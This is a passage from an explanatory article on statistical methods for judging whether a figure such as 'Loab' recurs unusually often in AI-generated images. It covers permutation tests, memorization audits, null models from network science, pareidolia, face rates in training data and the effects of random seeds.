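Suppose the woman appears in six of the 20 suspect pictures and two of the 20 controls. The tester shuffles the "suspect" and "control" labels across the 40 judgments 999 times and counts how often the "suspect" group contains at least six of the eight pictures judged to show her. This should happen about 117 times, which gives a p-value of (1 + 117) / (1 + 999), or about 12 percent.

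The earlier calculation for six out of 20 gave about 1 percent with the same 10 percent control rate because it treated that rate as exactly known. Two Loabs in 20 control pictures, however, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. If the tester found the woman in 20 of 200 control pictures, the p-value would fall to about 2 percent. Extra control pictures can therefore strengthen a test even without new pictures from the suspect prompt.

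The ones in the formula count the real labeling, which is just one more random arrangement if the null hypothesis is true. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which including it makes the test exact. Without the ones, the formula can give a p-value of zero, which is always wrong because the real labeling could have come up by chance. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake often in genetics. In their example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and correcting for the number of tests could not remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Someone who tests thousands of words for a chatbot's habits would face the same problem.

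### The case of memorized training images

The most thorough work on choosing a null model for generated pictures addresses a related question, whether a model reproduces pictures from its training data. Auditors usually compute a similarity score and call anything above a threshold a copy. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue that such scores are easy to invent but hard to calibrate, and they measure the effects of poor calibration.

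To test whether a whole model has memorized its training pictures, they use a relabeling test. The auditor needs a sample of generated pictures, a set of training pictures and an equally large set of held-out pictures, which were not used in training. The auditor computes how much closer the generated pictures are to the training set than to the held-out set, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real pictures and recomputes the difference. The p-value comes from the formula above. A model that has not memorized anything may have learned what its training pictures are like in general, but its output should not be systematically closer to them than to other pictures from the same source. If someone divided the pictures into the two sets at random before training, exchangeability holds by design and the test is exact, whatever measure of closeness the auditor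 uses.

An older test, from Meehan and colleagues (2020), uses the same three sets of pictures but a different null model. It checks whether generated pictures are closer to the training set than held-out pictures are. A model can fail this test without copying if it produces only typical pictures, since a typical picture is fairly close to all the others. Majhi and Bagchi demonstrated this with a simulated model that never saw the training points and drew from a narrower version of the true distribution. The older test gave a score of −9.8, where anything below about −1.6 counts as evidence of copying. The relabeling test gave a p-value of 0.91, because the generated points were as close to the held-out data as to the training data.

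They then ran both tests on 29 small image generators for which they could count the copies directly. Four generators copied heavily, 24 copied essentially nothing, and one was borderline, so they set it aside. With its original null model, the older test flagged 10 of the 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. When they drew the held-out pictures from a separate test set, it flagged 12.

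The relabeling test removed only part of the problem. When the auditors measured closeness by the share of generated pictures whose nearest real neighbor was a training picture, the test still rejected the null hypothesis for seven of the 24 models. These rejections were correct, because the models' output did tend to be slightly closer to their training pictures, but this tendency does not amount to copying. Counting only near-duplicates led to no rejections among the 24 and still detected all four models that copied. With ten copies planted among 500 generated pictures, this count detected them in every trial, while the nearest-neighbor share needed about 50 copies. The null model and the quantity being counted therefore both affect what a rejection means.

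When the question is whether a model has memorized one particular picture, there is nothing to relabel. Majhi and Bagchi examined 61 pictures from MemBench, a public collection of prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. For each, they measured the typical similarity between the original and the pictures its prompts generated. As controls, they also collected training pictures that the model had not memorized.

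A caption describes its original picture, so a picture generated from the caption will resemble that original more than it resembles a random one. A fair test compares this similarity with the similarity between other captions' outputs and their originals. The more obvious test ranks the original against random pictures by similarity to the generated ones. When the researchers applied it to 2,365 control pictures, it produced 596 discoveries, all of them false.

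The researchers then tried to make this comparison with less computation. They generated one picture for each of many control captions and resampled from the pool as if every picture came from the same caption. Typical similarity differs from caption to caption, but mixing captions in a sample averages out those differences. Medians of 21 similarities drawn from the pool had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for the medians of real captions, each with its own set of pictures. The null model was about three times too narrow, so modest similarities looked extreme, and the audit reported 47 memorized pictures.

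The repaired audit compared each of the 61 pictures with 300 control captions, for which the researchers generated 12 pictures each. It certified 36 of the 61 at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent, so on average at most 5 percent of the pictures on such a list should be mistakes. As a check, the researchers repeatedly set aside 61 controls and treated them as suspects. The audit wrongly certified at least one of them in 0.01 percent of 20,000 attempts.

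The count of 36 applies only to typical copying. When the researchers used the highest similarity among the generated pictures instead of the median, for the controls as well, the audit certified about 46. Some pictures therefore recur only occasionally. The benchmark's own rule, which flags a picture if any output exceeds a similarity of 0.5, found 39 but provides no error rate.

An audit's result can depend on whether it compares a prompt's outputs with one original or with a whole list of pictures. Stable Diffusion 2 often reproduces a layout that many training pictures share, such as the same room photographed with different floors. An audit that paired each prompt with one original certified none of 164 pictures, although three quarters of the outputs closely matched some picture on the list. When the researchers compared each prompt's outputs with the whole list, 189 of 197 prompts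 stood out. They present this result as descriptive because their control captions were not about flooring.

The audit of single pictures covers only one benchmark and three closely related models. For Stable Diffusion, nobody set aside a random half of the training data, so the relabeling test depends on how well the controls match the memorized pictures. One measure showed signs of an imperfect match.

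### From memorized pictures to motifs

An auditor can compare a suspected memorized picture with its original. A motif such as Loab has no known original, and there is no held-out set of women whom the model might equally well have learned, so the relabeling test has no direct counterpart for her.

The two failures of calibration do have counterparts. If a tester takes the first woman a prompt produces, runs the prompt again and finds that the new pictures resemble her more than random portraits, the result is as uninformative as the 596 false discoveries, because pictures from one prompt usually resemble one another. For a fair comparison, the tester runs 100 other negated-logo prompts, notes the first person each one produces and counts how often that person returns with 20 new seeds. Loab is remarkable only if she returns more often than most of these people.

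The second failure is pooling the pictures from all the control prompts. Suppose a tester runs 50 control prompts with 20 seeds each and finds that 10 percent of the 1,000 pictures show a woman who fits the rule for Loab. If 6 of the suspect prompt's 20 pictures show such a woman, that result would seem to have a p-value of about 1 percent. But the control prompts may differ widely, with many never producing such a woman and a few producing her often. If two of the 50 produce her six or more times, comparing prompts gives a p-value of (1 + 2) / (1 + 50), or about 6 percent. The pooled calculation tests whether the suspect prompt differs from the average prompt, as a great many prompts do.

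The number of control prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. With 19 control prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5 percent, however many seeds the tester runs for each prompt. When Majhi and Bagchi had only 61 control captions, this limit meant that the audit certified 32 pictures instead of 36.

For some claims, a tester can create a random split. To test whether negation tends to produce gaunt women, the tester could take 200 nouns from a dictionary, negate 100 of them at random, leave the rest unchanged and generate one picture for each. If negation has no effect on how often the women appear, every choice of 100 nouns is equally likely, so the labels are exchangeable by design. A positive result would support a claim about negation in general, but not one about the logo in particular. Swanson's prompt can't be part of such a split, because she reported it after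 seeing what it produced.

### Network science met the problem earlier

Researchers who study networks also look for motifs, which are small patterns of connections that occur more often than expected by chance. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (Bloem and de Rooij, 2019) describes the usual method, which is to count a pattern in the real network, count it again in many random networks, and call it a motif if the real count is unusually high. The random networks are the null model, and researchers have argued for two decades about how to make them.

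An early study of this kind found several significant patterns in the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Its random networks kept each neuron's number of connections but ignored where the neurons were, even though neighboring neurons are more likely to connect. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) built an artificial network of 900 points on a grid, joined at random but with nearby points more likely to connect. The construction favored no pattern, yet the standard test found the same significant motifs as in the worm. They also grew artificial networks by two variants of one simple rule. One three-point pattern was significantly too common under the first variant and significantly too rare under the second, although neither variant selected for or against it.

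Other work has found the same sensitivity. *Stability from Structure* reports that when a metabolic network was randomized in a different way, patterns that had been more common than expected became rarer than expected, and the reverse. In *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023) generated random networks that contained no motifs and tested them against four null models. The tests found almost no motifs when the null model matched the process that had generated the network. When it didn't match, the tests found spurious motifs, even after a strict correction for testing more than 9,000 patterns. They also point out that there is no general procedure for choosing the null model.

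*Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, a more recent study, shows a sensible way to choose a null model when the question is narrow. It tests whether excitatory and inhibitory connections form particular patterns by keeping the worm's wiring fixed and shuffling only which neurons use which chemical messenger. The wiring therefore cannot explain a difference between the real and shuffled networks. The equivalent for generated pictures is to keep the model, settings, subject and style the same and change only the feature that the claim is about.

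### What remains unexplained after a rejection

If a tester has done all this and Loab returns more often than the figures from 99 of 100 control prompts, the tester can say that the prompt produces her unusually often for prompts of this kind. At least four explanations are still possible, and any of them could produce the same counts and p-value.

The training data may contain many gaunt women with long dark hair, for example on horror posters, so the model readily draws such a face when the prompt gives little detail. The model may have memorized one widely copied picture. The woman may be a default image that appears when the model has not learned the words in the prompt. Or, if the model was trained to produce outputs that people prefer, that training may have favored something about her. The same uncertainty applies to text. The concentration of goblins in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality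 shows where to look for a cause, but the count alone can't show whether it was that personality's instructions or its training.

Each explanation leads to a further prediction. A memorized picture should return with nearly the same pose and background, while common training content should produce varied women of one general type. A default image should also appear for unrelated invented words. If a reward is responsible, the motif should become more frequent after the training stage that used that reward, although usually only the developer can check this. More than one explanation may be true, since a widely copied picture can also become a default image.

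Network researchers have also had to separate frequency from purpose. Many took an unusually common wiring pattern as a sign that evolution had selected it for some function. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) questions that inference, since general features of a network can make such patterns common without any selection. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) notes that a pattern can be statistically over-represented and have no function. Bloem and de Rooij treat the significance test only as a rule of thumb for finding patterns worth a closer look.

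A symbolic reading of Loab needs the same caution. A cheerful woman who returned equally often would have the same p-value, because the calculation doesn't include the sunken eyes and surrounding gore that made people suspect the model was revealing something.

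## How often do faces and human figures appear anyway?

Loab, like many figures that people report finding in generated images, is a woman with a clearly visible face. Before treating her as surprising, a tester needs to know how often people appear in the model's training images and in its output. Viewers and detection programs also report faces where there are none, which inflates any count.

### People in the training pictures

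The best-documented training pictures come from LAION, which publishes lists of links to web images with their captions. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of its largest collection, LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, says only that people "may be present" in the images, so other researchers had to count them.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran a person detector on 375,689,394 images from an earlier, smaller collection. They ignored figures less than 30 pixels wide or high and found people in 107,545,236 images, or 28.6 percent. One person checked the detector's results for 200 images and found 82.5 percent correct. In 10 percent, the detector had boxed something that was not human, and in 7.5 percent it had missed at least one person. Some of these errors cancel out, and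 others do not affect the count because the image contains another person. The true share could still be several points higher or lower.

Faces large enough to examine are less common. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from the larger collection and retrieved 464,161 images. They found 79,902 faces at least 48 pixels wide and high. At most 17.2 percent of the images therefore contain such a face, and the share is lower if any image contains more than one. Whether a claim refers to "a person" or "a face" affects the count, because a distant figure seen from behind counts only as a person.

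Both studies found more men than women. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labeled about 42 percent of the detected people as men and 35 percent as women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two classifiers on the same set of faces. One labeled 57 to 61 percent of the faces as men, and the other labeled more than 70 percent as men. People in their twenties and thirties dominated the sample.

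These shares partly carry over to generated pictures. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and had two versions of Stable Diffusion draw "a picture of a" person of each kind. The share of women in the training images for a word predicted the share in the generated ones fairly well, and a linear fit explained about 64 percent of the variation. The study can't show how often people appear unprompted, because every prompt specified a person and the researchers kept generating until they had 100 pictures with exactly one person of recognizable gender or had made 500 attempts.

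### People whom the prompt did not request

If a model given an empty prompt reproduced the proportions of its training data, roughly three pictures in ten might contain a person. But developers filter their data, and a nonsense or negated prompt does not have the same effect as an empty one. Midjourney's default images, for example, include portraits of women. In the small experiment with purely negative prompts mentioned earlier, seven of ten pictures contained a face, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 35 to 93 percent. Even the lower end is about twice the largest possible share of faces in the LAION-5B sample. Faces may therefore be much more common after a negated prompt than in the training data, but ten pictures from one old model can't show by how much.

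The difference greatly affects how surprising Swanson's first pictures are. If 17 percent of comparable outputs contain a face, four faces in four pictures will occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. If 60 percent do, it will happen about 13 percent of the time. Outsiders cannot look up the correct rate for Loab, because Swanson never named the program.

A tester with access to a model can measure these rates directly. The tester generates several hundred pictures for the empty prompt, for vague prompts such as "a picture", for invented names and for negated nouns, then records separately for each set how many pictures contain a human figure, how many contain a face, and how many contain a face that fits the written rule for the motif.

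### Faces that people see in noise

Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful form where there is none, such as a face in a cloud or a piece of toast. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, measured it with images of pure noise. They told participants that half of the images contained faces, although none did, and participants reported a face 34 percent of the time. When participants looked for letters instead, they reported one 38 percent of the time, so the tendency to see what they had been told to expect was not specific to faces.

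The design encouraged such reports. According to National Geographic, the 20 volunteers had first practiced on images with clearly visible faces. Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) used the same images with 82 adults in *No common factor for illusory percepts*. The noise consists of randomly combined blurry blobs of different sizes. Participants saw each image for 150 milliseconds. The first block included easily visible faces, the next had faces that were hard to detect, and the last was pure noise. The researchers used this order to make participants expect a face. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, a brain-imaging study with nine participants, also included training mainly to make illusory faces more likely.

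A tester therefore can't subtract the 34 percent from a count of Loabs, because it isn't the rate at which people spontaneously see faces. Generated pictures are also much less ambiguous than noise. But people who read that a woman haunts such pictures and then look through them are in a similar position to Liu and colleagues' volunteers, especially when the supposed woman is a dim shape in the background.

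An earlier experiment shows how much a viewer's expectations can shape the result. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people unstructured noise in which they firmly believed they saw the letter S or, in a second experiment, a smile on a face. The researchers used reverse correlation, which compares the noise images a person accepts with those the person rejects, to produce a picture of what people had in mind. Because the noise favors no shape, any shape that emerges comes from the person's choices. The same could happen with Loab. If her fans picked the 50 most Loab-like women from thousands of unrelated portraits and averaged them, the average would look like Loab even if the model had no tendency to produce her.

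Some images produce more illusory faces than others. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, asked people to count the faces they saw in noise images of varying complexity. The counts were highest at a medium level, and the researchers offer a simple model that explains why. It divides a face into four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. If each kind occurs at random, on average *λ* times per region, the probability of a face at a given place is

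*P = (λe<sup>−λ</sup> × e<sup>−3λ</sup>)<sup>4</sup> = λ<sup>4</sup>e<sup>−16λ</sup>*

The probability of a face at any one position and size is highest at *λ* = 0.25, at about 7 in 100,000, and falls to about 1 in 9 million at *λ* = 1. With fewer features, an eye or a mouth is usually missing, and with more, the wrong features spoil the pattern. A picture offers many positions and sizes for a possible face. With 10,000 of them, the model would predict an average of 0.7 faces per picture at *λ* = 0.25. Murky pictures with a moderate amount of detail may therefore yield many more "hidden" faces than blank walls or dense foliage, so the control pictures should have a similar texture to the pictures being tested.

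The faces people see this way are not typically like Loab. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, eight observers reported more than 1,000 faces in symmetrical noise. Only 21 percent seemed human. Observers described 17 percent as male and 3 percent as female, and gave no gender for the rest. They described 17 percent as old and 9 percent as sad. Hamilton and colleagues found almost the same gender imbalance in photographs of objects, where annotators described 16 percent of the illusory faces as male and 3 percent as female. *Social Perception of Illusory Faces* cites an earlier finding that people tend to see such faces as male, happy and rather young.

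This tendency may not hold for every kind of image. In *Faces on Her and His Mind*, subtitled "Female and Likable", Pavlova, Mayer and colleagues (2016) had people judge faces composed of food as male or female. Still, if viewers were merely reading faces into vague shapes, they should usually report men or creatures of no particular gender. Pareidolia may explain some of the dim figures in the background of Loab's later pictures, but it is a poor explanation for a clearly drawn older woman.

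### Faces that programs find in objects

Face detectors make different errors from people. Hamilton and colleagues collected about 5,000 pictures of objects in which people see faces and tested two versions of RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, on them. The two versions scored only 7.9 and 2.8 percent in average precision, which is high when a detector finds the marked faces with few false alarms.

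The researchers then trained both versions further on different kinds of pictures. More human faces made little difference, with scores of 9.8 and 3.6 percent. Animal faces raised the scores to 16.7 and 15.4 percent, and illusory faces raised them to 33.9 and 27.1 percent. The researchers suggest that people may see faces in objects partly because they evolved to notice animals as well as other people. The results matter to a tester because two detectors of the same design can give very different counts if they were trained on different faces.

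In the more recent experiment by Chen and colleagues, the results varied widely between programs. They cropped the same kind of pictures to the part that looked like a face, and RetinaFace detected a face in about 1 percent of these crops. YOLOv8, a general object detector, detected a person in about 9 percent, but in a subset of 400 pictures it did so equally often in crops of the background, so its detections had little to do with the apparent face. The models that chose between categories labeled from under 5 to 56 percent of the non-human faces "human", and their answers also depended on the wording of the question.

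If 100 of a tester's 1,000 pictures contain a face-like object but no person, and these rates hold for whole pictures, RetinaFace would add about one false face to the count and the model with the highest rate would add about 56. A detector such as RetinaFace is therefore a better choice for testing a claim about a clearly drawn woman. It would miss nearly all the faces that viewers see in the wallpaper, so it is a poor choice for testing a claim about those.

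People and face-detection programs share some errors. *Faces in Places* took parts of videos that an older face detector had wrongly marked as faces and paired them with parts of the same videos that it had correctly rejected. Eight people saw each pair for 20 milliseconds and were asked to look toward the face. They chose the detector's false alarm 55.5 percent of the time, when chance would be 50 percent. The overlap is small, so a tester can't assume that a program's false alarms will match those of viewers.

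### The price of a description

A face may be common while a particular kind of face is rare. To estimate how often "an older woman with long dark hair who looks sad" should appear, the tester multiplies a chain of conditional rates. Each rate applies only to the pictures that have passed all the earlier steps. The figures below are hypothetical:

| Step | Ordinary prompts | Gloomy prompts |
|---|---|---|
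| The picture contains a face | 30% | 70% |
| The face is a woman's | 40% | 60% |
| The woman looks over fifty | 15% | 30% |
| Her hair is long and dark | 20% | 40% |
| She looks sad | 25% | 70% |
| All five together | 0.09% | 3.5% |

Each of the other rates in the second column is at most three times the corresponding rate in the first, but the final rate is almost 40 times higher. The chance that at least one of 20 pictures shows such a woman is about 2 percent for ordinary prompts and 51 percent for gloomy ones. A tester who compares a prompt that produces gloomy pictures with ordinary prompts could therefore find a large excess that has nothing to do with this particular woman.

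Cantwell's prompts explicitly requested a face, so the first step in the chain is certain. With the other rates from the first column, the result rises from 0.09 to 0.3 percent. The result also depends on how the figure is described. ScienceAlert calls Loab "middle-aged", while others describe her as older. If "middle-aged or older" covers 35 percent of the women instead of 15, the result more than doubles, provided the later rates stay the same.

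Multiplying the overall shares of features to estimate how often they occur together is a common mistake, because it assumes that the features are independent. Suppose that 40 percent of all faces are women's and 20 percent have long dark hair. Multiplication gives 8 percent for women with long dark hair, but if everyone with such hair is a woman, the true share is 20 percent. Age can have the opposite effect. Older women more often have gray hair, so multiplication can overestimate the share of faces that are older women with long dark hair.

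Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found several such dependencies in LAION-5B. Women were overrepresented among younger faces and men among older ones, with the change coming at age 30 under one classifier and 40 under the other. Older faces were sad less often than expected if age and emotion were independent. The researchers measured these links with Ducher's Z. When two features occur together more often than expected, Z ranges from 0, for the overlap expected under independence, to 1, for the largest possible overlap. Z was 0.19 for women and happiness.

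Suppose that 40 percent of faces are women's and 40 percent look happy. If the two traits were independent, 16 percent of all faces would be happy women, and the maximum possible share is 40 percent. A Z of 0.19 puts the actual share at 16 + 0.19 × (40 − 16), or about 20.6 percent. About 51 percent of the women would then look happy, compared with 40 percent of all faces. A sad older woman may therefore be rarer in the training data than one would estimate from separate counts of women, older people and sad faces.

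These measurements are rough. On standard test sets, one classifier assigned the correct age group only 60 percent of the time, and the facial-expression program was right in 66.4 percent of cases. Having blinded raters count the whole description directly in the control pictures is safer, but the chain is still useful for planning. At a rate of 0.09 percent, 1,000 control pictures would contain about one such woman, so the tester would need many thousands to estimate the rate well.

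### From a similar woman to the same woman

Even if women of this type appear more often than expected, they need not be the same woman. People who claim that a face keeps returning usually rely on a feeling of recognition, which can mislead them. Kreichman, Brook and colleagues (2026), in *Have you really seen this illusory face before?*, showed participants a series of pictures and then tested their memory without warning. Participants were more inclined to say they had seen a picture before if it contained an illusory face, and stronger illusions had a larger effect. In another experiment, participants had to choose which of two pictures they had seen. When both were new, they picked the one with an illusory face more often than a similar picture without one. Their confidence ratings suggested a sense of familiarity rather than a false memory.

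The effect did not extend to photographs of real faces, which participants leaned toward calling new. The study is therefore more relevant to vague figures that viewers recognize as Loab than to detailed portraits.

Chance resemblance is a more general problem, because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of pictures. Among *n* portraits, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 portraits make 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950 pairs. Suppose that viewers would take one random pair in a thousand for the same person. This rate is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly lookalikes accumulate:

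| Portraits | Pairs | Expected lookalike pairs | Expected lookalikes of the first portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 | 1 |

Someone who browses 100 portraits for any two that match should expect to find about five pairs. If they decide in advance to look only for matches to the first portrait, they should expect 0.1 matches, one-fiftieth as many.

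"Keeps appearing" suggests at least three pictures of the same woman. If a model drew from 1,000 equally common looks, two random portraits would match one time in a thousand. A set of 100 portraits would then contain, on average, about five matching pairs but only 0.16 matching groups of three. Three matching portraits among the 100 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the looks are not equally common.

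Even so, the explanation could be that the model's faces lack variety in general. The probability that two random portraits match is the sum of the squared shares of all the looks:

*match probability = p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + p<sub>3</sub>² + …*

Suppose one of the 1,000 looks accounts for 10 percent of the portraits and the others share the rest equally. The match probability rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent. On average, 100 portraits then contain about 54 matching pairs, and ten of the portraits show the common look. A user would be right to say that this woman keeps appearing, but she might be the model's usual face for any woman, unconnected to the specific prompt.

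A face-recognition program can make the comparison less subjective. It reports a match if the similarity between the embeddings of two faces exceeds a chosen threshold. Its false-match rate, the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly matches, depends on that threshold and is usually higher for women of similar age and appearance than for random pairs of people. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 for random pairs and 1 in 2,000 for such women. A set of 100 portraits contains 4,950 pairs, so the program would produce an average of about 0.05 false matches at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher one.

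Two generated portraits usually have no real person behind them, so they can't be checked for a shared identity as two photographs can. The tester therefore has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as the same woman, and then measure how often faces from unrelated prompts are that similar. For Loab, the comparison faces should already fit her description, because the question is whether her images share a particular face or only a general type.

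How surprising four matching pictures would be depends on how common each look is, as well as on the resulting match rate. If two such women match 2 percent of the time, the model may be drawing from 50 equally common looks, in which case four random portraits will all match once in 125,000 attempts. But the match rate can also be 2 percent if one look accounts for about 14 percent of the portraits and the others hardly ever repeat. Four random portraits will then all match about once in 2,500 attempts, and more often if they come from the same prompt and so resemble each other.

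## What does repeating a prompt with new seeds show, and how many seeds are needed?

The comparisons so far assume that the tester has multiple outputs from the suspect prompt. Testers usually get them by seed resampling, which means running the same prompt and settings again with newly drawn seeds. The share of outputs that contain the motif estimates how often this model produces it from this prompt. The estimate's reliability depends on what the seeds change, how many there are and how the tester chose them.

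### What a seed controls

In a diffusion model, the seed determines the grid of noise that the model turns into a picture. Some programs add more noise at each later step, and the seed determines that too. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) separated the effects of the two by starting pictures with one seed and switching to another partway through. The starting noise largely determined the content, and the later noise had no visible effect.

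The starting noise most affects whatever the prompt leaves open. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it strongly affects colors and poses regardless of what the prompt describes. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) reports that it also affects the arrangement of objects, the overall style, stray artifacts and whether the subject appears. One reason may be that random noise is never completely even. For example, a grid that happens to be slightly brighter at the top can steer the network toward drawing sky there before the prompt has had much effect.

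In a language model, the seed fixes a sequence of random numbers that the program uses to pick words. In one simple scheme, if three candidate words have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, as in the earlier example, a random number between 0 and 0.70 selects the most likely word, a number up to 0.95 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. Another prompt with the same seed gets the same random numbers but has different candidate words and probabilities, so a seed should leave a much less recognizable trace in text than in pictures. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely word, so the seed has no effect and twenty identical answers count as only one.

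### The traces that seeds leave in pictures

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* tested 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds in two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million pictures. The researchers then trained a program that identified the seed from the picture alone more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. They could not tell which details the program relied on, but certain seeds tended to give grayscale pictures, white skies or borders, and seed 50 sometimes added a photo frame. With the same seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same place when the prompt's adjective changed.

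In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts to compare the effects of changing the seed and changing one style term. The new seed changed the picture more, with a median of about 0.7 on a standard measure of visual difference, compared with 0.4 for the new style term. They also recovered the seed from the finished picture in all 1,000 trials with Stable Diffusion 3.5, and report that they could do the same for about 95 percent of the pictures they studied from CivitAI, a site where users share generated images. If someone claims that a figure keeps appearing in images from an openly available model, outsiders may therefore be able to check whether the published pictures came from only a few seeds.

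Seeds also affect how often a picture has a particular property. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds, making 480 pictures with each of five seeds. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0 percent of pictures and the worst in 28.3 percent, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.00012). On new kinds of objects, the figures were 38.3 percent for the best seed and 17.5 percent for the worst. The researchers suggest that some seeds tend to produce layouts with room for four separate objects.

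The same thing could happen with a motif. Someone who tries 480 prompts with one seed has 480 pictures but only one sample of starting noise. If that noise favors centered portraits, all 480 pictures may lean toward them.

*VisualPrompter* (2025) provides some evidence that seeds matter less. It reports that two models' average scores on a benchmark of over a thousand prompts hardly changed across five seeds, and argues that the seed affects layout more than meaning. This is compatible with the other findings, because the benchmark checks whether a picture contains what the prompt requested. Loab's defining feature is that nobody requested her, so she belongs to the part of the picture that the noise can vary most.

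A shared seed can make even different models produce similar images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models trained on the same pictures often produced nearly identical images from the same noise, even when their designs and training procedures differed. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports a weaker effect across several releases of Stable Diffusion, whose pictures resembled one another more with a shared seed than with independent ones. If two related models both produce a picture of a woman from the same seed, the second picture is therefore partly a repeat of the first.

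### Ten recurring pictures and one seed

The study of default images by Simonen and colleagues shows how much can depend on whether prompts are repeated with new seeds. For the manual part of the study, they wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to understand but that a user might plausibly type. These included invented names, corrupted words such as "Greagoft", web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, abbreviations and "glitch tokens" (odd strings known to confuse language models). They ran each prompt once in version 6.1, always with seed 123456, and got four pictures per prompt, 520 in total.

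Two of the researchers sorted the pictures by similarity and found ten motifs that recurred across unrelated prompts. They gave the motifs names such as "Lady-Birdhead", a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The motifs still appeared when the researchers added a style such as cubism to a prompt. When they placed the unknown words in a longer prompt with familiar ones, the familiar words dominated and other pictures replaced the default images.

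When the researchers then changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images. The images shared some motifs, but the researchers write that a viewer might not connect them. They conclude that keeping the seed fixed is the best way to produce default images. However, a caption in the paper says that default images "remain consistent across varied seeds and prompts". The two statements may refer to different things, since a general theme such as women and birds can persist while the specific picture changes. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

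A fixed seed can produce this result even in a model that doesn't favor any picture across seeds. In the one-line scheme described earlier, a word with no learned meaning may barely change the prediction from the one for an empty prompt. Two such words with the same starting noise will then lead to nearly the same picture. A model with a different default picture for every seed would therefore still give all 130 words the same picture at seed 123456.

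Midjourney's method is not public, but one possible explanation is that the program derives its four starting grids from the seed in the same way each time. All 520 pictures would then have begun from the same four grids of noise. The experiment can't show whether the model has ten default images or has thousands and produces only a few of them at any given seed.

Fresh seeds would show whether the model has a few default images or many. A tester could run the 130 words again, each with its own random seed, and keep one picture per word. If the model has ten equally common default images and every word triggers one, each image will appear about 13 times. If it has a thousand, the tester should expect about eight matching pairs and probably no group of three.

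### Clusters without a chance count

For the second part of the study, Simonen and colleagues collected 189,432 short prompts by ordinary users from Midjourney's public channels, with four pictures for each, or 757,728 in total. Most of the pictures used random seeds. None of the ten default images from the first part appeared, which the researchers expected because of the random seeds.

That is a reasonable explanation, but other things had changed too. Only 51,712 of the pictures came from version 6.1, which had produced the original ten, though another 108,868 came from version 6.0, which gave very similar default images. The prompts also differed, since most users type words that the model knows. Because the researchers searched for groups of similar pictures, they could have missed a single Lady-Birdhead. To isolate the effect of the seed, a tester would have to change only the seed.

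The search did find 4,715 other groups of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. They contained 36,243 pictures, about 4.8 percent of the collection. Half had five pictures or fewer, and the largest had 100. The researchers had grouped the pictures by their embeddings and discarded groups whose prompts shared words or had similar meanings. The groups that were left showed portraits, intricate cityscapes, a town on a floating island and a person walking up an endless staircase, among other subjects.

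The researchers chose the thresholds for this procedure by looking at the results. They computed more than 100 solutions with different settings before deciding how similar in meaning a group's prompts could be. This is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar data, and they report that the largest groups were stable across several settings in smaller trials. But the total of 4,715 depends on the thresholds, and they don't estimate how many groups the procedure would find by chance.

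The number could be large. Version 3 contributed 173,468 pictures, which make about 15 billion pairs. Suppose each picture has one of a million equally common looks. Two random pictures would then have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, yet the collection should contain about 15,000 matching pairs and about 760 groups of three or more. Filtering by prompt would remove few of these groups, because pictures that match by chance usually come from unrelated prompts.

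The filter can also miss a real connection between prompts. A program that compares sentences may rate "freedom" and "new beginning" as dissimilar, but both could reasonably lead to a person watching the sunrise. A group like that would show that the model uses a common symbol and interpreted both prompts correctly.

To estimate how many groups would appear by chance, a tester could run the same procedure, with the same thresholds, on an equal number of Midjourney pictures made from detailed prompts that the model clearly understands. If those pictures also produced thousands of groups, most of the 4,715 would need no special explanation, but if they produced only 50, default images would account for nearly all of the 4,715. Simonen and colleagues published their data, so others could also set the thresholds on half of the prompts and count the groups in the other half.

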